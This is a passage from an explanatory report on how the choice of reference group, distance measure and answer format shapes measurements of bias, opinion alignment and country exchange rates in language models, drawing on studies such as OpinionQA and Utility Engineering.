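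The list for the reference group matters just as much. Antoniak and Mimno tested how well pairs of published lists could be told apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists of family words for women and men ("sister" and "mother" against "brother" and "father") scored 0.909, while lists of surnames for Black and White Americans scored 0.050. Many surnames are common in both groups, and both lists included Harris and Robinson. A small gap between these lists would be very weak evidence that a text is free of racial bias, because the lists overlap.

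Some methods also pair each word with a counterpart on the other list, and the pairing affects the result. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs in a well-known list of male and female words, the embeddings no longer showed one dominant direction for gender. For words about social class, shuffled pairs produced a stronger direction than intended pairs such as "richest" and "poorest".

The problem also occurs outside word embeddings. Czarnowska and colleagues tested their two-way sentiment classifier for gender differences, first using explicit gender terms and then using typical male and female names. They found strong evidence of a difference with the explicit terms (p = 0.00000001) but none with the names (p = 0.87). The explicit terms covered eight gender groups and the names only two, so the extra groups may explain part of the contrast. Still, a paper could have reported either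 result as its test for gender bias. The hiring test by Gao and colleagues represents race only by names, and its results might change with other names.

Antoniak and Mimno advise evaluators to trace where a word list came from, publish it in full, and repeat the measurement with other lists for the same group. The last step is the most informative because it shows directly whether the conclusion depends on which words were chosen.

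### The four-fifths rule

US employment guidelines have long specified a reference group. Under the four-fifths rule, as set out by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the reference is the racial, ethnic or sex group that an employer selects at the highest rate. If another group's rate is less than four-fifths of that rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages the group whether or not the employer intended it. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing law may apply to selection tools that use AI.

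The rule dates from 1978, and its future is uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" on unintentional discrimination in hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency, defends the legal protection behind such guidelines as one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

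There is a good case for using the best group as the reference, even if the rule itself is dropped. The evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance which group is privileged, and any group can turn out to be the disadvantaged one. Group sizes don't affect the reference, so a large group can't pull it towards its own score, as X does with the weighted average. All the gaps are in the same direction, so they can't cancel out. The best group's result also shows what the procedure can achieve for at least some people, whereas an average can be poor for everyone.

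The main weakness is that a very small group can become the reference by luck. Suppose an employer selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group (30%), 100 of 400 from a second (25%) and 3 of 10 from a third (30%). The second group's rate is 83% of the highest, which passes. If the employer selects one more person from the third group, that group's rate rises to 40%. The first group's rate is then 75% of the highest and the second group's is 63%, so both fail.

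Under the guidelines, the four-fifths threshold is a first check. A larger difference may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and the agencies can look at results over a longer period. They can also treat a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice. An AI benchmark that adopts the threshold without these exceptions omits the guidelines' provisions for chance.

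Gaps from the best group are also hard to compare across models, because each model may have a different best group, as each error measure did in the speaker-verification study. A gap can shrink just because the best group's results got worse. If X's error rate rises from 10% to 14%, Y's gap disappears and Z's falls from 10 points to 6, even though the model has not improved for any group.

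## Which human groups a model's opinions are compared with

Scores for a model's opinions also depend on which human population the model is compared with, such as US liberals, Swedes or the members of one party. Changing the population can change the conclusion about the same model.

### From survey question to alignment score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out what has become the standard method. They turned 15 polls by the Pew Research Center into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The method has five steps:

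1. Give the model a poll question with lettered options and no other context.
2. Record the probability that the model's next word is each of the letters, leave out the "refused" option, and rescale the rest to add up to one. This is the model's answer distribution.
3. Work out what share of a group chose each option, using the poll's weights to correct for who took part. This is the group's distribution.
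4. Measure the distance between the two distributions.
5. Turn the distance into a score from 0 to 1, and average the scores over all questions.

For step 4, Santurkar and colleagues number the options in order and use the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of options they move. With N options the distance can't exceed N − 1, so the alignment score of model m with group G over a set of questions Q is

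A(m, G) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [1 − W(D_m(q), D_G(q)) / (N − 1)].

For ordered options, W is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals. An invented example with four options:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model, running total | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Group, running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

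The gaps are 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so W is 1.0 and the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0. Many other distances would give both models the same score.

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions of nine older models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Each group was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

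### A sign flip between liberals and conservatives

In OpinionQA's published results, the difference between two OpenAI models' scores changes sign depending on which ideological group they are compared with. The table gives both models' scores for five such groups. OpenAI trained davinci only to predict text, and trained text-davinci-003 further on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
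|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model davinci is 0.001 closer to liberals than to conservatives, but 0.004 closer to the very conservative than to the very liberal. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which way it leans from the same data. text-davinci-003 is closer to the liberal side in both pairs, by 0.038 and 0.050. Of the nine models, only davinci changes direction between the two pairs.

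The table gives no error estimate, which matters for gaps as small as davinci's. Because of rounding alone, the 0.001 lead could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.002. The choice of questions adds more error. If the difference between a model's scores with two groups had a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions, the average difference over 1,498 independent questions would have a standard error of about 0.0013. The 0.001 gap would then be less than one standard error from zero, and the 0.004 gap about three. Questions from the same poll tend to resemble one another, so the real error is probably larger. It is safest to conclude that davinci leans neither way. The gaps for text-davinci-003 would still be clear even if the error were five times as large.

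A model can resemble one group most overall but be closer to another on some topics. On religion, for example, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. Across demographic traits such as ideology, income and education, the group it resembled most overall was also the closest on only 57.5% of topics.

The two models also differ on income. Davinci scored higher with people earning less than $30,000 (0.801) than with those earning $100,000 or more (0.777), while text-davinci-003 scored lower with the low earners (0.692) than with the high earners (0.708). Santurkar and colleagues suggested that models like davinci might reflect the people who write on the internet. They also noted that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the crowdworkers who had supplied feedback for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model.

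### Why divided groups look well represented

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. Many models answer surveys almost at random, and random answers resemble those of an evenly divided group.

On a yes/no question, the Wasserstein distance is just the difference between the two shares of "yes". That gives these alignment scores:

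| Model | Group split 50/50 | Group 90% yes | Group 10% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes half the time | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always says yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The model in the first row has no opinion, yet it matches the divided group perfectly. It scores much lower with the other two groups, and its score is the same with both even though they hold opposite views.

Such a model can appear to lean toward one group. If 60% of liberals and 15% of conservatives say yes to a question, it scores 0.9 with liberals and 0.65 with conservatives. On a question where liberals mostly agree and conservatives are split, it would appear closer to conservatives.

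Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The US Census Bureau runs the survey, which asks about facts such as sex, health insurance and military service. People's answers split almost evenly on some questions (nearly half are male) and very unevenly on others (very few gave birth in the past year). Each model's answers were about equally spread out on both kinds of question. The labelling of the options did affect the answers, because the models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A.

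The researchers removed this effect by asking each question with the options in many orders and averaging the results. After that, models trained only to predict text spread their answers almost evenly across the options, whatever their size. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than people's. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

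A model has no sex or health insurance, so random answers to census questions are perhaps unsurprising. A more telling test used the Pew polls behind OpinionQA and two sets of international opinion surveys. Again, a model's alignment with a group tended to rise with the entropy of the group's answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread. In the Pew polls, people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and Santurkar and colleagues had reported that text-prediction models represented these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers, and the same study had reported that every model represented them poorly.

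This would also explain davinci's high score with moderates, and perhaps its tiny sign flip. It's a less convincing explanation for text-davinci-003, which usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the apparent shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could come from the models' bias towards certain letters and positions. But Santurkar and colleagues say their results held when they changed the order of the options. Three of the most heavily trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, also didn't fit the pattern before the correction for order.

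### Flat, confident and middling answers in newer models

For recent models, the random-answer effect depends on how researchers obtain the answer distribution. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compares reading the probabilities of the answer letters, as OpinionQA does, with asking the model to write what percentage of people would choose each option.

Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey by how well their answers matched those of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. Mongolia came second, level with the United States and other Western countries, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers to the survey are spread almost evenly over the options, and so are the percentages the model wrote. Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model shares Mongolian opinions, but the score can't establish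 that it does.

The letter probabilities, by contrast, are too concentrated. On a scale where 0 means total certainty and 1 means a perfectly even spread, people's answers to the survey average 0.77. For the three models that Liu and colleagues examined, the written percentages average between 0.83 and 0.87, and the letter probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51. As in the second row of the yes/no table, a confident model scores best with groups whose members agree with each other and with the model.

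Other tests show that confident models match divided groups poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) presents situations with two possible actions. Where people split about 50/50, many models chose the same action nearly every time, which is almost as far from the human split as possible. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found a similar result for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which differed from nearly every subgroup on the questions that divided people most.

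The 2023 finding doesn't hold in its original form for all recent models, but how much a group's members agree with each other still affects the group's score, and can raise or lower it. The two distributions can also differ in their most likely answer, as they did on 37% of questions when Liu and colleagues asked models to predict a group's opinion. A country's opinions can therefore match the percentages a model writes down even when the model itself would give a different answer.

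A third habit is choosing the middle of the scale. The European survey study by Wightman and colleagues uses only the answer that a model gave most often in 20 attempts at each question. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always picks 5 scores about 0.75 without taking a position on anything, while one that always picks 10 scores about 0.55.

In that study, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.581. Wightman and colleagues say Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to choose midpoints (their appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7), which may explain part of Claude's lead over GPT-5.5. To check whether this tendency also explained the differences between groups, the researchers scored an artificial model that always chose the exact midpoint. Choosing midpoints couldn't account for the main results, although it may have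 contributed to the results for some groups.

### Rankings of groups by reward models

Developers often use a reward model during training, which scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines whose opinions these models reward. Elle had seven open reward models score every option of 493 OpinionQA questions, converted the scores for each question into a distribution, and compared it with the distribution of answers from each of the 60 groups.

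The size of the scores depended mainly on the reward model. On PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on AI conversations, one model had an alignment of 0.930 with all respondents combined and another only 0.732. The order of the groups varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was highest for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much lower for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05).

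Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and also matched people earning under $30,000 well. Groups with more extreme political views tended to rank low.

The reward models rank the groups consistently, but random answers would produce a similar ranking. Low earners' answers are among the most evenly spread in these polls, and models that all gave nearly even answers would rank the groups in the same order, so the consistency doesn't show that the reward models share any opinions. Scoring an even spread of answers against the same 60 groups would show how much of the ranking needs another explanation.

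### National averages and the people inside them

A national average mostly reflects the majority. Suppose a minority makes up 15% of a country's population, and 90% of the minority and 30% of the majority agree with a statement. Then 39% of the country agrees. A model whose answers agree with the statement 39% of the time scores 1.0 with the nation, 0.91 with the majority and 0.49 with the minority.

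*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using an adapted OpinionQA method with two other measures of distance. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Asking in a local language, or telling the model which group to represent, reduced these gaps but did not close them. Reporting only each country's average over all topics would have hidden most of this.

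An average over several countries, like an average over social groups, depends on how each one is weighted. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight countries by population, so that large countries don't dominate. Montenegro, with 1,609 respondents, therefore counts for nearly as much as the United Kingdom, which has 1,684 respondents and roughly a hundred times the population. Weighting by population wouldn't change the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, but it could move a country near the mean from better represented than average to worse.

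Differences between countries could come only from differences in their respondents' age, education, religion and other characteristics. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting each country's respondents to resemble the whole sample. The spread between countries barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The positions of individual countries were less stable. Israel, for example, started about 0.02 below the mean. It rose to about the mean when the researchers capped the most extreme weights, but stayed near its original position when they dropped the respondents who would have received those weights.

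Whether a person's country matters more than their other traits depends on the questions asked. Across all the questions that every model answered, country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's alignment scores, depending on the model. This was about as much as 15 personal characteristics explained together, or more. On the 21 questions about basic values, such as the importance of tradition or success, country explained much less for most models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may partly capture a country's political climate and media.

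One result from the same study supports comparing groups. When the researchers allowed for models changing their answers between attempts, the overall scores became quite uncertain (DeepSeek V4's could lie anywhere from 0.594 to 0.650), but the differences between groups stayed about the same.

### A group's opinion and an individual's

After choosing a group, researchers still have to decide what counts as its opinion. If 51% of one group and 99% of another answer yes, both groups have the same most common answer. A model that always answers yes matches both perfectly on that measure, but scores 0.51 and 0.99 when compared with their full distributions of answers.

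How well text-davinci-003 seems to represent a group depends on whether its answers are compared with the group's typical answers or with the full range of them. Santurkar and colleagues found that the model's answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. The model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if compared only with their typical answers, but it reproduced little of the disagreement among them.

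In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with each group's most common answer. They asked 11 models from 2024 and earlier how many people would agree with various rules of behaviour. All 11 came closest to people under 40. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to people earning less than $30,000. The study had only 100 human annotators, so the income groups are small and these results are rough.

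Many developers want a model to adapt to a particular user, whom they may describe by age, education, region and similar traits. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such profiles using 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and 55 questions. They measured accuracy by the correlation between a model's answers and the person's own. They also counted how often the model's answers were closer than the person's real answers to the centre of that person's demographic group. A randomly chosen member of the group would be closer about half the time.

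| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Closer to group centre, profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models, including the first three in the table. All five gave answers closer to the group's centre than people's own answers usually are. Qwen2.5-7B also moved towards the group's centre but became less accurate. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by stereotyping.

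Someone who knows only a person's age, education and region can hardly do better than guess the typical answer for such people, and that answer is nearer the centre than most individuals' answers are. A program that always gave the group's median answer would be closer to the centre than the individual nearly 100% of the time. Good scores are therefore possible with little information about the individual, which is a good reason not to treat the high percentages as evidence of personalisation.

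Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced the pull towards the group's centre. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. But its answers did not get closer to the person's. Its accuracy fell to 0.539 with conversations about careers and 0.574 with conversations about investments, both below the 0.584 it achieved with no information.

Comparing a model with a group one question at a time can also miss which opinions go together. Suppose half of a group supports one policy, the other half supports a second, and nobody supports both. A model that answers yes or no to each question independently, with equal odds, matches the group's 50% support for each policy, yet a quarter of its simulated people support both. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found that two methods of making a model represent a group ranked in opposite orders on these two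 measures. Fine-tuning on Reddit posts matched the answers to individual questions better. Telling the model which group to represent was slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, although neither method did this well.

### Where the political centre lies

Whether a model is "left of centre" depends on which group's average counts as the centre. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should reduce income differences, on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly), and the model answers 2. That answer is to the left of the public in a country where the average is 2.6, but to the right in one where the average is 1.8.

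The choice of parties matters in the same way. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models with German parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a quiz that matches voters with parties. With the statements in English, the models' average agreement was 36.3% with the far-right AfD and 43.4% with the centre-right CDU/CSU. A "left minus right" gap is therefore 7.1 points larger if the AfD represents the right than if the CDU/CSU does, and 8.3 points larger with the statements in German. Either choice is valid, depending on whether the comparison is meant to be with the far right or the centre right.

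In Switzerland, the change is large enough to reverse the result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models with six parties, first on a voting-advice questionnaire and then on real referendums. The table shows the results for eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 67 policy questions with four possible answers | 48 proposals, yes or no |
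| What represents each party | The answers of its elected members | Its official voting recommendations |
| Correlation between a party's position, from left to right, and agreement with the models | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Social Democrats (left) or Die Mitte (centre) | Social Democrats ahead by 4 points | Die Mitte ahead by 22 points |

Barmettler interprets this as a difference between abstract principles and concrete decisions, which may be right, but the comparison group changed too. A party's members can disagree with one another and with its official recommendation, so "Social Democrats" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two columns. The proposals that reach a referendum also differ from the topics in a questionnaire, and Barmettler warns that the change from four possible answers to two affects the size of the differences.

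Some of the agreement between models and parties arose because some models voted no on most proposals. Grok 4.20 supported only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large only 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model that always votes no agrees with each party exactly as often as that party recommends a no, so its closest party is the one that opposes the most proposals, whatever the party's reasons. The second row of the yes/no table shows the same effect for social groups.

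The position of the Swiss centre also depends on how parties are weighted. Barmettler tested 66 models on the questionnaire and measured their distance from the average position of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models were to the left of that average. The right-wing SVP supplied 58 of the members, or 32%, while the two parties furthest left together supplied 34%. If each party counted equally, the SVP's weight would fall to 17% and the combined weight of the two left parties would stay at about a third. The centre would then move left, and the same answers would make the models look less left-wing.

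Models can also be compared with voters. GPT-5.4 agreed with the public on 47 of the 48 Swiss referendums, and Grok agreed on 29. By this standard, GPT-5.4 looks almost perfectly representative of Swiss voters, but many of the results were public well before its release, so it may have memorized some of them.

The language of the question can change the model's own answers. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), English prompts produced the most left-wing and libertarian answers, while Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian prompts produced more centrist or right-leaning ones. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the prompting language accounted for five times as much of the systematic variation in models' political neutrality as the choice of model did. In Barmettler's test, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of proposals, but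 Mistral Large did so on 50%.

The language of the questions complicates comparisons between countries. Wightman and colleagues asked the models every question in English, while the people in their survey answered in their own languages, so their ranking shows how close each public is to the models' English answers. A Bulgarian who uses a model in Bulgarian might get answers closer to Bulgarian opinion, or further from it.

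## Forced choices between groups

A model's opinions can match a population's without showing how the model would weigh that population's interests against another's. To measure this, some researchers make a model choose between groups, for instance between saving ten lives in one country and ten in another, and don't let it answer that the two count equally. From many such choices, they work out which groups the model favours and by how much.

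### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, carried out the best-known study of this kind, on 23 models, the newest from late 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes as short statements. The main list has 500, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth.
2. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It may reply only "A" or "B".
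3. Ask ten times in each order, and record the share of the 20 replies that favour each outcome.
4. Fit a number to every outcome, its utility, so that the utilities predict these shares.
5. Test the predictions on pairs left out of the fit.

The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers ask about only 8,965 of these pairs, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

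The fit uses a Thurstonian model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. Each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.25, it picks x 92% of the time.

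For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the left-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o gave its preferred answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random program scored 58.7% on that measure, because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent value systems.

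Newer models also show this coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. For choices about countries, the fits predicted 93.4% of held-out answers on average and never less than 89.1%.

These accuracy figures measure how often the fit predicts the right outcome, but not how strongly the model prefers it. A model that had no preference between two countries but always chose the same one would look as coherent as a model with a strong preference.

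### From utilities to exchange rates

Like Bradley–Terry scores, utilities have no natural zero. They have no fixed unit either, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 3 doesn't change any predicted choice. So a utility of zero doesn't mean that an outcome is neutral, and an outcome with a utility of 2 isn't twice as good as one with a utility of 1.

To get figures that people can interpret, Mazeika and colleagues vary the quantities. They estimate the utility of saving N lives in country X for several values of N, then fit the curve

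U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. If both curves have the same slope a, then

N_Y / N_X = exp((b_X − b_Y) / a).

A constant added to all the utilities cancels out in the numerator, and a scale factor applied to all of them cancels out in the fraction. The exchange rate therefore has a definite meaning even though the individual utilities do not. The study found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

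The exchange rate depends on the slope as well as on the gap between the countries. If the gap, b_X − b_Y, is 0.46, one life in X is worth 1.6 in Y with a slope of 1, and 10 with a slope of 0.2. With the lower slope, the model's choices depend much less on how many people survive. A high exchange rate can therefore come from strong favouritism or from insensitivity to numbers, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

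A single rate also holds only if the slopes are equal. If the utility of saving N people is ln N for Japan and 1.25 ln N − 2.3 for the United States, one Japanese life is worth 6.3 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth about 250, or 2.5 each. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves fit closely, and they leave out any group whose curve fits badly, but a close fit for each country doesn't guarantee equal slopes.

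A model's choices may also depend on how it interprets the question. The prompt presents the two options as observations about the world, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, in the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that models may assume different starting points. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. They found little distortion from this in practice. But a similar problem could affect comparisons between countries, because news that 100 patients have survived is more welcome from a place where they would probably have died. Preferring that news isn't the same as being willing to sacrifice people elsewhere, which the word "trade" suggests.

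### Choosing the reference country

Mazeika and colleagues plot every country's rate relative to Japan. They could have used any other country, because the rates are reciprocal. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a blog post that applies a similar method to newer models, summarises the original result as valuing Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones. Combined with the ratio of ten to one for Japan, this gives:

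| Reference country | Nigeria | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| United States | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Ratios multiply where gaps add:

(A/B) × (B/C) = A/C.

A reader can therefore change the reference by division without changing the order of the countries. However, the choice of reference affects which countries look overvalued or undervalued. Japan is sixth of the 11 countries, so with Japan as the reference, five look overvalued and five undervalued. With the United States as the reference, all ten others look overvalued, and with Nigeria, all ten look undervalued. Any error in the reference country's curve also shifts every other country's rate by the same factor.

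The choice of reference group matters more when researchers average exchange rates across models. Suppose one model values a Japanese life at ten American lives and another values it at a tenth of an American life. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 American lives per Japanese life, but it is also 5.05 Japanese lives per American life, so each country's lives appear to be worth about five times the other's. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues avoid the problem by using the geometric mean when they combine models.

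### Comparative and absolute ratings

All these calculations take the model's choices as given, but the choices can depend on how researchers ask for them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They asked each question three times and averaged the results.

Their survey test used 180 questions from international opinion polls, with answers from people in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the four options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Both changes significantly affected the answers of all five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

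That benchmark is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, so a modest shift exceeds it, but even a modest shift can reverse a comparison. If two countries average 0.40 and 0.50, a model that scores 0.43 in one format and 0.55 in the other is closer to the first country in the first format and to the second country in the other.

The hiring test looked for preferences that a model might not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six contrasts. In the comparative format, a model saw both letters and rated its preference from "strongly prefer" one to "strongly prefer" the other. In the absolute format, it rated each letter separately by how likely it would be to select the candidate, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other.

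Khan and colleagues also varied the length of the scale, the role given to the model, and whether it had to explain its rating. The table shows the size of each effect, with an asterisk where p is below 0.01. Preferences run from −1 to +1. The columns for scale length and role give a standard deviation across three versions, and the other two give a difference between means.

| Cultural contrast | Comparative or absolute | Scale length | Role | Explanation |
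|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism / collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence / restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long / short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity / femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Switching between comparative and absolute ratings clearly changed the results on three of the six contrasts. Comparative ratings were more spread out, while absolute ones clustered around neutral. A model that gives both letters 4 out of 5 shows no preference, but it may still "somewhat prefer" one when it has to compare them. The better format depends on the use, since an employer who screens applicants one at a time needs the absolute result, while one who has to pick between two finalists needs the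 comparative one.

The effect of role is weaker evidence of instability. Khan and colleagues expected a hiring manager, a career coach and a job applicant to judge the letters alike, but their prompt also says that the hiring manager works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to favour some values over others. The effect is largest for long-term orientation, where such a phrase seems most relevant.

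One further test grouped 65 countries by only one or two of the six cultural contrasts, to check whether a few measurements can represent a whole culture. In both human and model data, the result matched the grouping by all six little better than chance. In a second test, models told to answer as a typical person from a given country were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries were from one another. An optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Some of the distance may arise because national averages cluster near the middle of a scale, while a model picks a single option.

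*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) found that the answer format can also change which model looks more biased. It tested three small models with multiple-choice, agreement-scale and free-text versions of the same questions. In one question, a girl found maths too easy and a boy feared failing it, and the models were asked who was bad at maths. Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in multiple choice, strongly disagreed on the agreement scale that the boy was bad at maths, and answered "The boy" in free text.

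### Allowing a neutral answer

If a model can say that it has no preference, the evaluator has to decide how to count that answer. Suppose a model is indifferent in 90 of 100 trials, picks A in 8 and picks B in 2:

| Treatment of the 90 neutral trials | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% |
| Count each as half for A and half for B | 53% |
| Force a choice, with ties broken evenly | 53% |
| Force a choice, with every tie going to A | 98% |

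The 80% share comes from ten trials, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. Converting the shares to exchange rates widens the difference between them. If the combined standard deviation in the Thurstonian formula is 1, a share of 80% implies a utility gap of 0.84, and a share of 53% implies a gap of 0.075. If the slope is set so that the first gap gives an exchange rate of 10, the second gives 1.2.

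BBQ, the bias benchmark that Merzlyakova and colleagues used, includes both ways of counting. Its score leaves out "unknown" replies when the text contains the answer. When the text doesn't, more "unknown" replies bring the score closer to zero. If A is the stereotyped answer, the same 100 replies score +60 by the first rule and +6 by the second, on a scale from −100 to +100.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that their forced choices already allow for indifference. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, regardless of which option came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. They interpret the constant "A" as an expression of indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, as in the third row of the table. This averaging made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

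Averaging over the orders works only if the model breaks ties by position. If it breaks them by country, the averaged result still moves towards the fourth row.

Khan and colleagues tested for this by asking GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another. They used the same 11 countries as the exchange-rate study, compared every pair in both orders, and repeated everything three times. They ran one version with a four-point scale that had no neutral option and another that added a midpoint, "No preference".

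On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. When the scale included a "No preference" midpoint, the model chose it in 100% of comparisons, and all 11 countries scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the original finding doesn't replicate when the model has a neutral option, and that the question format largely produced the apparent preferences.

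But their test compared only one life with one life, so it can't distinguish a tie-breaking habit from a strong preference. If GPT-4o favours Japan only when the numbers are equal, it should save two Americans over one Japanese person, and an exchange rate of ten to one would be badly wrong. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the numbers, which is the best evidence for a stronger preference, but their figure comes from fitted curves rather than a direct choice between one life and ten. Offering the neutral option with unequal numbers would test the disputed claim much better.

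### The case for forcing a choice

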